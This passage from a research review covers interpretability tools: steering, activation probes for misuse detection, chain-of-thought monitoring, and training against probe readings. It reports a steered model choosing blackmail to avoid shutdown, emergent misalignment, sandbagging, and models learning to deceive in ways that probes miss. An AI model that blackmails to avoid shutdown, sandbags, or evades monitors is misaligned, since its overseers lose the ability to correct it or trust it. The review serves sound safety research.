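This is the best evidence that a correct location can help, but the researchers had confined the information to a known set of weights. Ordinary training may spread it much more widely. Boglioni and colleagues accept this, and suggest that developers who train on sensitive data might confine it to chosen weights from the start. A developer who knows in advance what a model shouldn't learn can filter it out of the training data, and retraining doesn't easily undo the effect. Unlearning is more useful for problems found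 later.

### What steering costs

Steering vectors, which are often the difference between two average activations, change a model only while it runs, without changing its weights. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared such vectors with other methods on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. For each concept, the researchers contrasted 72 responses that mentioned it, written by a language model, with 72 ordinary responses. They then steered two small Gemma 2 models towards the concept while the models followed unrelated instructions.

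Another language model rated each reply from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give a score of 1.5. A zero on any rating makes the score zero, so a method can't score well just by filling every reply with mentions of bridges.

| Method | Average score (maximum 2) |
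|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, which trains a small change to the activations | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model only) | 0.676 |
| LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a single direction trained to detect and steer | 0.543 |
| Difference between averages | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 |
| Direction from a linear probe | 0.098 |

Prompting also improved much more than the steering methods on the larger model. Prompting may have an advantage because developers train these models to follow instructions. That would make the comparison unfair as a test of theories, but an operator who wants a model to behave differently can simply use the prompt.

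Reading information from a model is different from changing its behaviour. Probes, for example, were among the best methods in the study at detecting concepts, but the directions they learned were among the worst for steering.

With every steering method, the model followed instructions less well as the steering strength increased. In the earlier layers, steering past a certain strength also made the concept appear less in the replies. One likely reason for the damage is that the researchers added the vector at every token, whether or not the concept belonged there. An operator has to find a strength that changes the behaviour without ruining the rest of the reply, and for some concepts no such strength may exist.

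Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underrated SAEs because it relied on automatically generated labels that were often poor. They labelled features by matching them to users' tags on Stack Exchange posts, and kept only the best matches. SAE steering then scored close to LoRA but still below prompting. The comparison probably favours the SAEs, because the researchers tested them on concepts for which they had already found good features, while LoRA's score came from the original AxBench concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts than on the original ones, which suggests that the new ones were easier.

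The labels given to features matter. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe two features in an Anthropic model that both seem to stand for "green". When the model was asked about the colour of grass, suppressing one of them changed its answer to "Red". Suppressing the second had no effect, and that feature turned out to be about green in the number codes that programmers use for colours.

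In a small test, Claude Opus 4.7 had to predict which feature in each of ten groups of similar-looking features would change a particular answer. Its rankings were scored from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst), so random guessing would average 0.5. With the texts that most activated each feature, Claude scored 0.457, hardly better than guessing. Information about which later features each one influences improved the score to 0.381. An engineer who picks a feature by its label may therefore easily steer with the wrong one.

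### Edits as experiments and quick repairs

Defenders of editing and steering can reply that these methods don't have to beat fine-tuning to be useful. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage". The damage makes steering less useful in a product, but it is still a good way to test whether a feature does what its label suggests. Meng and colleagues likewise present ROME as a tool for studying how models store knowledge, not for large-scale use.

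Prompting can't replace steering when researchers want to know what a particular feature does. Goel and colleagues used a scenario in which a model could avoid a shutdown by blackmailing someone. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses. Strengthening one feature related to desperation made the model choose blackmail, while strengthening similar-looking features had no effect, so an auditor would know which one to watch. Anthropic also used steering this way when it suppressed evaluation awareness.

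But a successful edit is weaker evidence of where a model stores a fact than it seems. If ROME can rewrite a fact at layers where the model doesn't store it, then rewriting the fact at layer 6 doesn't show that it was stored there. Hase and colleagues raise this problem for the many studies that check a location by editing it. A better experiment would also make the same edit elsewhere and show that it fails.

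The case for quick repairs is more mixed. Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that erasing ten concepts from Gemma takes about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations with PISCES and 2.8 × 10¹⁶ with RMU, about 56 times as many. But the PISCES figure excludes training the SAEs, which takes a lot of compute. ROME changes only one fact at a time and in one direction, so correcting a model's answer about which city a landmark is in doesn't correct its answer about which landmark is in that city. For most urgent problems, an operator would do better to try adding a sentence to the prompt first and edit the model only if that fails.

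Anyone who has access to a model's weights or activations and knows where a safeguard lies can use the same methods to weaken it.

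## Monitoring a model's internal activity while it is in use

Operators can also leave a model unchanged and monitor its activations for signs of trouble. Probes are well suited to this. In AxBench, they were much better at detecting concepts than at steering. In January 2026, Google DeepMind and Anthropic both published accounts of probes for detecting attempts to misuse their models. This is probably the closest that white-box methods have come to everyday use.

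### From labelled examples to an alarm

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's models. For labelled examples, security experts supplied short attack requests and harmless requests that look similar, such as a question about how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017. A probe trained without these lookalikes could score well just by detecting that a request was about computer security. The researchers also added ordinary traffic from Google's products, with personal information removed.

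They then chose a layer in the middle of the model and trained the probe on its activations. Anthropic's probe reads every layer because its researchers found that using fewer let more attacks through.

A prompt has one label but may have thousands of tokens, so the probe has to combine its token scores into one. The simplest way is to average them, but this works badly on long prompts. Suppose the 20 tokens of a harmful request score +10 each and all other tokens score −1. In a prompt of 40 tokens, the average is 4.5, which is suspicious. In a prompt of a million tokens, it is −0.9998, almost the same as the −1 a harmless prompt would get.

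Taking the highest score instead solves this problem but makes false alarms more likely on long prompts. If each harmless token had a one-in-a-million chance of an abnormally high score, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would have a 59% chance of containing at least one. As a compromise, the probe that Kramár and colleagues preferred computes a weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and takes the highest of these averages.

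Finally, someone has to set the threshold above which the probe raises an alarm. The researchers chose the one with the lowest weighted error on a separate set of examples. They counted a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack, and 25 times as heavily as a false alarm on a harmless security question. Those weights are a judgement about how serious each kind of mistake is, and studying the model's internals can't determine them.

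When an alarm goes off, the system can refuse the request or pass the conversation to a slower, more accurate check. The better choice depends mostly on how rare harmful messages are.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that 10 of every million messages are harmful. A probe catches 90% of the harmful ones and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the rest:

real alarms = 0.9 × 10 = 9

false alarms = 0.001 × 999,990 ≈ 1,000

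A monitor that catches 90% of harmful messages and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless ones sounds good. But if 10 in a million messages are harmful, a company that blocked every flagged message would turn away about 1,000 harmless requests to stop 9 harmful ones.

The same probe is very useful as a first filter, because a more expensive second check then has to process only 1,009 messages instead of a million. If the second check had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the probe's, about 8 real alarms and 1 false one would remain. In practice, both will misclassify some of the same messages. The second check also never receives the harmful message that the probe missed, so an operator would usually set the probe's threshold low and let the second check clear the extra false alarms.

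This arrangement, called a cascade, saves computation only if the filter uses little of it, and a probe uses very little. The model already computes its activations to write a reply, so the only extra work is multiplying them by the probe's weights. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) estimates that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B would take about 377,000 operations per token. Running the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier would take about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

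### Anthropic's cascade

Cunningham and colleagues built their cascade for Claude Sonnet 4.5, to stop it from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The probe reads the conversation while Claude is still writing its reply. If the score passes a threshold, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 fine-tuned for the purpose reads the exchange too, and the system combines the two scores:

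final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Reading a reply as it appears makes training harder, because each label describes a whole exchange. Two conversations might open with the same innocent chemistry question, and only one of them go on to something dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe to score the shared opening as 50% likely to be harmful. The researchers avoided this by weighting the error at each token t by

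exp(zₜ) ÷ Σ exp(z)

where z is the probe's raw score, averaged over the last 16 tokens, and the sum runs over the tokens in the exchange. Tokens that the probe scores as harmless get almost no weight, so there is no real penalty for scoring the innocent opening as innocent. A confident false alarm gets a lot of weight. The averaging keeps one odd token from setting off an alarm.

For a month starting in December 2025, the researchers ran the system on real traffic as a shadow deployment, scoring conversations without acting on the results. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system would have refused 0.05%, or 500 per million messages. The true rate of harmful messages is unknown, but if they were as rare as in the example above, at least 490 of those 500 refusals would be mistaken.

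The cascade used about 40 times less computation than an earlier one-stage classifier, but not all of that saving came from the probe. Anthropic had already built a cascade with a small language model as the filter and a more efficient second stage. The version with the probe used about 8 times less computation than that one and had a slightly higher refusal rate (0.05% against 0.036%). People paid to break the new system found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. At the older cascade's rate, they would have found 1.7 on average. These counts are too small to show whether the probe made the system harder to break.

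Cunningham and colleagues also tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks. It did almost as well as the fine-tuned Haiku 4.5 but flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the two worked better than using either alone or combining two text classifiers. The probe's scores correlated less with the text classifier's than the two text classifiers' scores did with each other.

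This is the best evidence here that reading activations has a benefit besides using less compute. But the benefit could also come from model size, because the probe read the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, a larger model than the ones behind the text classifiers. Comparing the probe with a text classifier built from Sonnet 4 would show how much of the benefit comes from reading activations.

### When the inputs change

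Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes only on short prompts and short conversations, then tested them on different material. They hid attacks in huge amounts of code, combined them with known jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards), and had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite them as stories. They also used conversations that start innocently and gradually become malicious. All figures in the table are percentages, and lower is better.

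| Method | False alarms, short ordinary prompts | False alarms, long ordinary prompts | Missed attacks, short | Missed, long | Missed, gradual | Missed, known jailbreaks | Missed, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 1.1 | 0.5 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 70.5 | 47.6 |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.0 | 13.6 | 11.4 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 3.0 | 14.2 |
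| Attention probe, which learns how to weight the tokens | 0.3 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 2.4 | 43.4 |
| Preferred probe, highest ten-token average | 0.7 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 2.4 | 42.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the prompt | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 8.7 | 20.7 |

The linear probe that averages over all tokens missed 99% of the long attacks, as expected from averaging over so many tokens. The probe that takes the highest running average missed few attacks, but it raised false alarms on 13.6% of long ordinary prompts and on 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, which would make it unusable for blocking.

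Training an attention probe on long prompts also cut the share of long attacks it missed from 88% to 1.3%. But this made training 22 times as expensive, because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the chips' memory. The preferred probe did nearly as well after training on short prompts alone, though it still missed about a quarter of the gradual attacks and over 40% of the stories.

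Kramár and colleagues describe their best probes as comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Flash had a somewhat lower weighted error than their preferred probe (2.04% against 2.64%). Using the probe for most prompts and Flash for the 8% on which the probe was least certain gave a lower error than using either alone. The error bars are wide in both comparisons.

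Google has since added probes that detect cyberattacks to the public versions of Gemini, and the researchers say their findings informed that work. A white-box method therefore changed a real safeguard, which most of the research in earlier sections has not done. How much the probes improve safety depends on what Google would have done without them. If it would have had a language model read every prompt, the probes mostly save money. If that was too expensive and Google would have checked only some prompts, or none, the probes catch attacks that would otherwise have been missed. The second case seems closer to how companies behave, since a monitor as capable as the model itself could double the cost of running the model.

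### How much understanding a probe contains

Before these probes went into Gemini, some of the same researchers expected a more interpretable kind of detector to work better. An ordinary linear probe can use every number in an activation, so it may rely on patterns that are peculiar to its training data. A probe limited to a few SAE features, each representing a recognisable concept, should be less likely to do this and so should work better on unfamiliar inputs.

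Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported in March 2025 that this was mostly wrong. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts to detect harmful intent in messages to Gemma 2 9B, then tested them on different datasets with jailbreaks the probes had never seen. They also included prompts that only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

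The ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe on a single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training examples. A probe on about 20 features did well on new prompts of the familiar kind but clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation also did worse on unfamiliar prompts, which suggests that the SAE had lost some relevant information.

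SAEs did help in one way. Their features revealed that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in irrelevant formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. Smith and colleagues fixed this before running the comparison, so the linear probe also benefited from what the SAE had revealed. They admit that this tilts the result slightly against SAEs, but think they could have found the problem without one.

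*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni and Engels, 2025) reached a similar conclusion after looking for difficult detection tasks where SAEs ought to have an advantage. SAE probes sometimes won on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of ordinary methods didn't reliably beat the ordinary methods alone. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the researchers say they had wanted SAEs to win, and were repeatedly fooled by promising results that disappeared once they tried hard to find a strong baseline.

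These results are evidence against using SAEs of that period as detectors. They are much weaker evidence against using SAEs to explore a model when nobody knows what to look for, which Smith and colleagues still recommend. The team nevertheless moved most of its effort away from SAE research because of both these results and similar ones from other groups. It also said that linear probes seemed good enough to monitor the most capable models with little compute, and ten months later several of its members described using probes this way for Gemini.

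Smith and colleagues don't know why the linear probe works so well. The model might have a single representation of harmful intent that the SAE failed to find. Or it might have no such representation, and the probe might be adding up traces of many other concepts that tend to accompany harmful requests. The probe would be equally accurate on the test in either case, but it could fail in different situations. Someone who knew which explanation was true might be able to predict those failures, whereas the researchers at Google had to find theirs by testing.

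A working probe therefore reflects rather little mechanistic understanding. Its builders usually can't say what the model does with the information the probe reads, and they don't need much insight to design it. Kramár and colleagues tried about 2,500 designs using AlphaEvolve, a system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the best versions. The best design was about as accurate as the researchers' own.

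For these reasons, the probes' success only weakly supports the larger programme of explaining how models work, though they are no less useful as alarms. A critic could fairly call them ordinary classifiers with an unusual input, but a defender could reply that interpretability researchers built them using what they had learned about where information sits in a model.

### When the written reasoning becomes less informative

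To detect misuse, developers can use either a probe, which reads the model's activations, or another model that reads the same text. The probe's main advantage is that it needs less compute. The stronger reason to read activations is to detect misbehaviour by the model itself. Current models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of bad intentions, but this works only as long as the model writes down the reasoning that would reveal them.

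OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares three monitors: one that reads only the model's written reasoning, one that sees only its actions and answers, and one that sees everything. The reasoning-only monitor generally did worse on GPT-6 Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because Astra writes shorter reasoning and sometimes none at all. The monitor that saw everything also generally did worse, but the one that saw only actions and answers did better.

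Longer reasoning closed much of the gap, but not in every case. In one set of health questions, a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, while its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. A monitor reading that justification would probably have missed the prompt's influence.

Astra is also much better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI gave models problems to solve, along with odd instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction 61% of the time, compared with 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When it was told to think about anything except a trivia question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered the question correctly.

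That question probably needed no written reasoning. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed inside unrelated text, so the text should still be informative when a task is hard enough to require written reasoning. But fewer tasks now require it. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measured what models can do without writing any reasoning. GPT-5.5 could answer questions that take a person about three minutes, with 50% reliability, and this length had doubled roughly every year since 2019. According to OpenAI, tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that it may have grown about tenfold with Astra, which would have taken more than three years at the earlier pace.

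Mistakes in training can also make a model's written reasoning less trustworthy. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes how Anthropic accidentally exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to the training signal in about 8% of training episodes. A model trained this way could learn to write reasoning that looks good to the grader.

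OpenAI still relies mainly on reading a model's written reasoning, usually called its chain of thought (CoT). But *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that developers need ways to audit models beyond CoT monitoring.

A model can solve a problem without writing down its reasoning, but it still has to do the computation in its activations. That is a good reason to research activation monitoring, which OpenAI lists among the alternatives it is investigating, but it doesn't show that a probe can recover reasoning that no longer appears in the text. The activations have to contain the information in a form that a probe can read, and someone has to train the probe to read it.

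### Labelling what nobody can see

The analogy with misuse fails when it comes to training. The evidence of misuse is in the text, so a security expert can read a request and decide whether it asks for help with an attack. Even this is harder than it sounds. Kramár and colleagues suspect that labelling errors explain some of their probes' apparent failures, and when Gemini rewrote attacks as stories, they had to check that the results were still harmful.

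Labeling an example as deceptive is different because the label describes the model's state. A model that does badly on a test of dangerous capabilities might be unable to do better, or it might be underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI points out that the model's actions alone may not show which is true. Researchers can't label examples of sandbagging for a probe if they can't tell which ones they are.

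Researchers can get labeled examples of deception by telling a model to lie or underperform. A probe trained on those examples may learn to detect a model that is following an instruction to pretend, whose internal activity could be quite different from that of a model that deceives for its own reasons. Training a model to deceive has a similar weakness, since planted flaws can be easier or harder to detect than natural ones.

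Researchers can also take the labels from the model's written reasoning. This gives examples of spontaneous deception, but only those where the model wrote something incriminating. Suppose a model deceives 100 times and its reasoning reveals 60 of them. If a probe catches 54 of the 60, its builders will report a hit rate of 90%. Its real hit rate could be from 54% to 94%, depending on how many of the other 40 it catches. A developer would want a probe for those 40 cases because the written reasoning doesn't reveal them.

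Experiments that change the prompt can reveal some influences that a model doesn't mention, but they mostly describe groups of answers rather than individual ones. If adding a hint raises the share of replies choosing option A from 40% to 60%, and never pushes a reply away from A, then the hint made the difference in a third of the replies that chose A with the hint. The experiment doesn't show which third, so labelling all of them "influenced by the hint" would be wrong for two thirds of them.

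Anthropic had a milder version of this problem with its noisy probe for evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview. When the probe disagreed with the text descriptions, Anthropic couldn't tell which method was wrong, because it had no reliable label for what the model had recognised.

A noisy probe might still be worth running if people treat its alarms as a reason to investigate. For example, an investigator could rerun the task with different incentives and see whether the model does better. Each confirmed case would also provide a better label for the next probe. But investigators can't estimate how many cases the probe misses unless they also check a random sample of the conversations that raised no alarm. If deception is rare, they might have to examine a very large number of innocent conversations to find a single missed case.

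## Using internal readings to shape training

A developer who can read a bad trait from a model's activations could use the reading during training to keep the trait from forming, as well as to detect it once the model has learned it. The least direct way is to use the reading to choose the training data. Developers can also add or remove a direction in the activations while the model trains, or reward the model for a good reading. The more directly training depends on the reading, the greater the worry that the model will learn to produce good readings without behaving any better.

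### Tracing a bad trait to its data

Sometimes researchers can trace a behaviour directly to faulty data using an internal reading, as they did with the malformed examples that made Claude Opus 4.6 suddenly switch languages. More often the connection between data and behaviour is less obvious. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

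Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside the model. They first showed that other kinds of bad training data could have the same effect as bad code. They generated wrong answers to 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set. Every set made the model broadly misaligned. After training on bad car advice, for example, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly.

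The researchers then used an SAE with 2.1 million features to compare the model's activity on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most and steered with each one. They selected ten that could make the original model misbehave and make the misaligned models behave better. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Their explanation is that GPT-4o learned from its pretraining text to imitate many kinds of people, and imitating a villain is one way to get better at giving bad advice. Fine-tuning strengthens this imitation, which also leads to bad behaviour on subjects other than cars.

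This feature also gave early warning of misalignment. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples, mixing good and bad. The behavioural test detected misalignment once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad, but the feature's activity had already risen substantially at 5%, or 300 bad examples. Its activity was also higher in a model that had learned to cheat on programming problems. That model scored zero on the main misalignment test but was more deceptive in other tests.

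A developer who noticed the rise could go back and check the data. How much this adds is unclear, because the feature was compared with a test of only 44 questions. A language model told to check all 6,000 answers for mistakes might have found many of the 300 bad ones directly. We also don't know whether the models trained on 5% bad data were already misaligned in some way that the test missed, or were fine and only closer to becoming misaligned.

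Wang and colleagues point out that their case was easy because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for. When they ranked the features without using the test questions, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100, but someone would have had to read the list and guess which ones mattered.

Ordinary fine-tuning was enough to repair the model. About 120 examples of secure code reduced misalignment to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%, although some related bad behaviours took longer to fade. The features helped explain the problem and might have revealed it sooner, but the repair didn't depend on them.

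Training on bad advice also weakens good traits. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, examines the features whose activity fell most. The one that fell furthest seems to represent the model's usual role as a helpful assistant. Strengthening it brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model without making the replies incoherent. This works about as well as retraining on 120 clean examples, but an operator would have to keep strengthening the feature whenever the model runs.

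Developers might be able to remove the source of these personas earlier, by filtering the training data. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models and searched a million web documents for related text. The search repeatedly returned stories about villains and domination. This suggests that developers might filter out such stories, but it doesn't show that a model trained without them would be safer, and the model might just be worse at understanding fiction.

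Developers can also screen fine-tuning data before they use it. Chen and colleagues proposed this in Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (2025), which builds a steering vector v for a character trait such as evil or flattery. According to *Shifting the Gradient* (2026), a language model answers questions while playing a character with the trait, then while playing one without it, and a second model removes answers that don't fit. As with other steering vectors, v is the difference between the average activations for the two sets of answers.

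To screen a dataset, the developer runs the model on each training answer and on the answer it would have given by itself, then computes

shift = v·h (training answer) − v·h (model's own answer)

where h is the average activation over the answer. A large positive shift suggests that training on the example would move the model towards the trait. Chen and colleagues report that this flagged some examples that a language model reading the text had let through. This is where a white-box filter could be most useful, because bad influences that are obvious in the text don't require one.

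### Changing the activations during fine-tuning

Developers may want to keep training data that has a bad side effect, perhaps because it also teaches the model something useful. For such cases, Chen and colleagues use preventative steering. To keep a model from becoming evil, they add the evil vector to its activations throughout fine-tuning and stop when fine-tuning ends.

Suppose we measure the trait by the activation's position along v. The model starts at 1 and would fit the training data best at 5, so ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until the model reaches 5. If the developer adds 3 along v during training, the model is already at 4 and has to learn only 1 more. After the developer removes the added vector, the model is at 2. If the developer adds 6 instead, the model is at 7, so training moves it down by 2. Removing the vector then leaves the model at −1, with less of the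 trait than it had at the start.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models, gives the same reason, that with the vector added, the model doesn't need to move in that direction to fit the data. Real training is more complicated, because a model can express a trait in many places and along many directions.

Concept ablation fine-tuning does the opposite and removes the direction during training. Casademunt and colleagues introduced it in 2025. If d is a direction of length 1 that represents an unwanted concept, they replace each activation with

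h' = h − (d·h)d

In one method, researchers ablate a concept's direction during fine-tuning. This sets the concept's strength to zero, so the model can't use that direction to fit the data and has to learn the task some other way. The researchers stop ablating once training ends. They chose the directions by interpreting SAE features or the main directions in which activations varied. In models fine-tuned on insecure code, the method reduced misaligned answers about tenfold, and the models still learned the coding task.

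Ablation should work when a model can fit the data in more than one way. For example, a model can learn to write insecure code by becoming malicious in general or by learning a narrow habit, and ablation makes it harder to become malicious. Ablation should fail when the task requires the concept being removed. *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, gives the example of a model learning maths from text written in pirate-speak. Goodfire found that simply removing the pirate directions from each training update doesn't work, because the model finds another way to talk like a pirate. Goodfire says that other algorithms can separate the maths from the pirate-speak, and it calls the general principle "not fighting backprop", after the procedure that computes the updates.

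Inoculation prompting is an alternative to both methods that doesn't use a model's internals. The developer adds an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples and leaves it out afterwards. The reasoning is much the same as for preventative steering. Because the prompt already accounts for the bad behaviour, training puts less pressure on the model to change its general character. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that adding this one sentence substantially reduced emergent misalignment in three settings, while the models still learned the narrow task. Adding a sentence to a training run is also much easier than adding a vector.

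Developers can also mix in safety examples or penalise the model for drifting from its original behaviour. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) writes the penalty as

loss = task loss + λ × difference from the original model

This is less selective than steering because it discourages useful changes along with harmful ones. But the developer doesn't have to know in advance which trait to worry about, whereas a persona vector protects only against the trait it was built for.

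A fix that passes ordinary tests may still be incomplete. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) finds that common remedies for emergent misalignment can leave it hidden, so that the model behaves well until something in the prompt triggers it. The study covers inoculation prompting but leaves out preventative steering, which it describes as uncommon in commercial training. Preventative steering might have the same weakness, since it also trains the model under a condition that later disappears.

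### Rewarding a good reading

Changing activations during training limits how a model can learn, but the training goal stays the same. A developer can also put the reading into the goal:

loss = task loss + λ × reading

The reading might be a probe's estimate of how likely a reply is to be toxic or dishonest, and λ sets how much weight the reading gets. In reinforcement learning, the developer uses the reading as part of the reward instead.

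The most elaborate example comes from Goodfire. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to train Gemma 3 12B to correct its own hallucinations, which are false claims that it presents as fact. Goodfire announced a new funding round the same month, and it has an obvious commercial interest in showing that training on internals works. The method has four steps:

1. Gemma answers questions on subjects such as biology and law. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable model with web search, labels the factual claims as supported or not.
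2. The researchers train one probe to find claims in Gemma's text and another to estimate which are false.
3. When a claim looks false, a separate prompt asks Gemma to keep it, retract it or correct it.
4. Two more probes, trained to imitate Gemini's verdicts, score the retractions and corrections. Gemma's reward is this score multiplied by ratings for clarity and relevance.

The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Of those 58 percentage points, 35 came from inserting the corrections into the answer as Gemma wrote it, which seemed to make the rest of the answer more careful. Another 13 came from the corrections themselves, and 10 came from the trained model hallucinating less without any help. Most of the gain therefore depends on running the probes while people use the model. The original Gemma hallucinated roughly 30% less when the researchers gave it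 the same monitoring and inserted its corrections.

The trained model scored better while making almost as many factual claims per answer as before (63.4, compared with 63.6). Its results on ten standard tests barely changed, apart from a two-point fall on a test of general knowledge. But the system caught only 56% of the remaining hallucinations and mishandled 42% of those it caught, so it properly fixed or retracted about a third of the remaining hallucinations.

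The strongest argument for the probes is their low cost. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 on computing rewards for the first 300 training steps, and they estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost $344,000. The savings don't show that the probes teach the model as well as Gemini would. Gemini also graded the final results, so if it makes systematic errors, the probes may have learned them and the evaluation wouldn't reveal them. The researchers did check samples by hand.

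Goodfire protects the reward probes by running them on a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the trained model's text. The trained model can't change the reading by rearranging its own activations, because the probes don't use them. After training, the probes worked about equally well on the activations of either model. But the frozen copy receives only the text, so it works like a text classifier built from a model's activations. That is fine for false claims, which are in the text, but it would be much less useful against a model whose bad intentions don't appear in anything it writes.

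In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025), Wehner and Fritz fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on toxic internet comments, adding to the loss a probe's toxicity estimate, read from the model being trained. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of toxic replies from 22% to 38%, while fine-tuning with the probe penalty raised it to 35%.

Wehner and Fritz also tried preference training, in which the model learns to favour one of two replies. Toxicity fell from 23% to 11% when a text classifier chose the better reply, and to 14% when a probe chose it. The test had only 100 prompts and one training run per method, so the difference is three replies and could easily be chance. The text classifier also did the final scoring, which favours the model trained with it. The experiment can't settle which method is better, but it gives no reason to prefer a probe for a fault that anyone can see in the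 text. They make the same point, and present toxicity as a practice case for deception.

### Losing the instrument

Suppose a model deceives someone in 100 of every 1,000 replies, and a probe catches 90 of them. The developer penalises the model for high probe readings until the probe flags only 9 replies per 1,000. If the probe still catches 90% of deceptive replies, the model now deceives someone in 10 of every 1,000. But if the model has learned to deceive in ways the probe mostly misses, it may still deceive someone in 100 of every 1,000, with the same 9 replies flagged.

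The main objection to training on internal readings is that the penalty may change only the reading and not the behaviour, and the developer can no longer use that reading to tell whether this has happened. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, popularised the objection in 2025 under the name "the most forbidden technique". *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) and Wong, Engels and Nanda's *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) both report cases in which the bad behaviour continued although the probe's readings had improved.

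Losing a working probe would matter most for faults that are hard to detect any other way. If a toxicity probe stops working, the developer can still read the model's replies, but there may be nothing to replace a deception probe. A developer who uses the probe only for auditing keeps an independent check, but has to find another way to fix the faults it reveals.

*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* agrees with the critics about straightforward uses on language models, but defends the wider research programme by analogy with the human brain. Believing that a distant friend is suffering is enough to make us feel bad, so our reward system seems to respond to some of the brain's internal states. This makes the general idea more plausible, but doesn't show developers how to apply it safely. *goodfire and training on interpretability* repeats the objection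 against Goodfire in particular, though its author isn't sure whether it applies when a developer chooses which parts of a training update to keep.

One reply is to keep some tools out of training. Goodfire suggests using faster tools, such as SAEs, during training and saving slower ones, such as activation oracles, for the audit. It admits that this idea is still hypothetical and that tools built on the same assumptions about how models represent concepts might fail together.

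Wehner and Fritz tested a weaker version, in which the reserved instruments were more probes of the same kind. After preference training with one probe, the reserved probes scored a random toxic reply higher than a random harmless one about 94% of the time, compared with 87% after training with the text classifier. Training with a probe therefore damaged the other probes less than training with the text classifier did. Ordinary training can spoil an instrument too, but this result comes from a single run of a small test and is weak evidence about other types of tool.

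Another reply is to refit the probe as the model changes, which *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* does after every update. On 100 prompts that pressed Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, to contradict its own beliefs, honesty rose from 47% to 63% with one linear probe and to 75% with a group of them. The model's general abilities hardly changed, and its answers stayed coherent.

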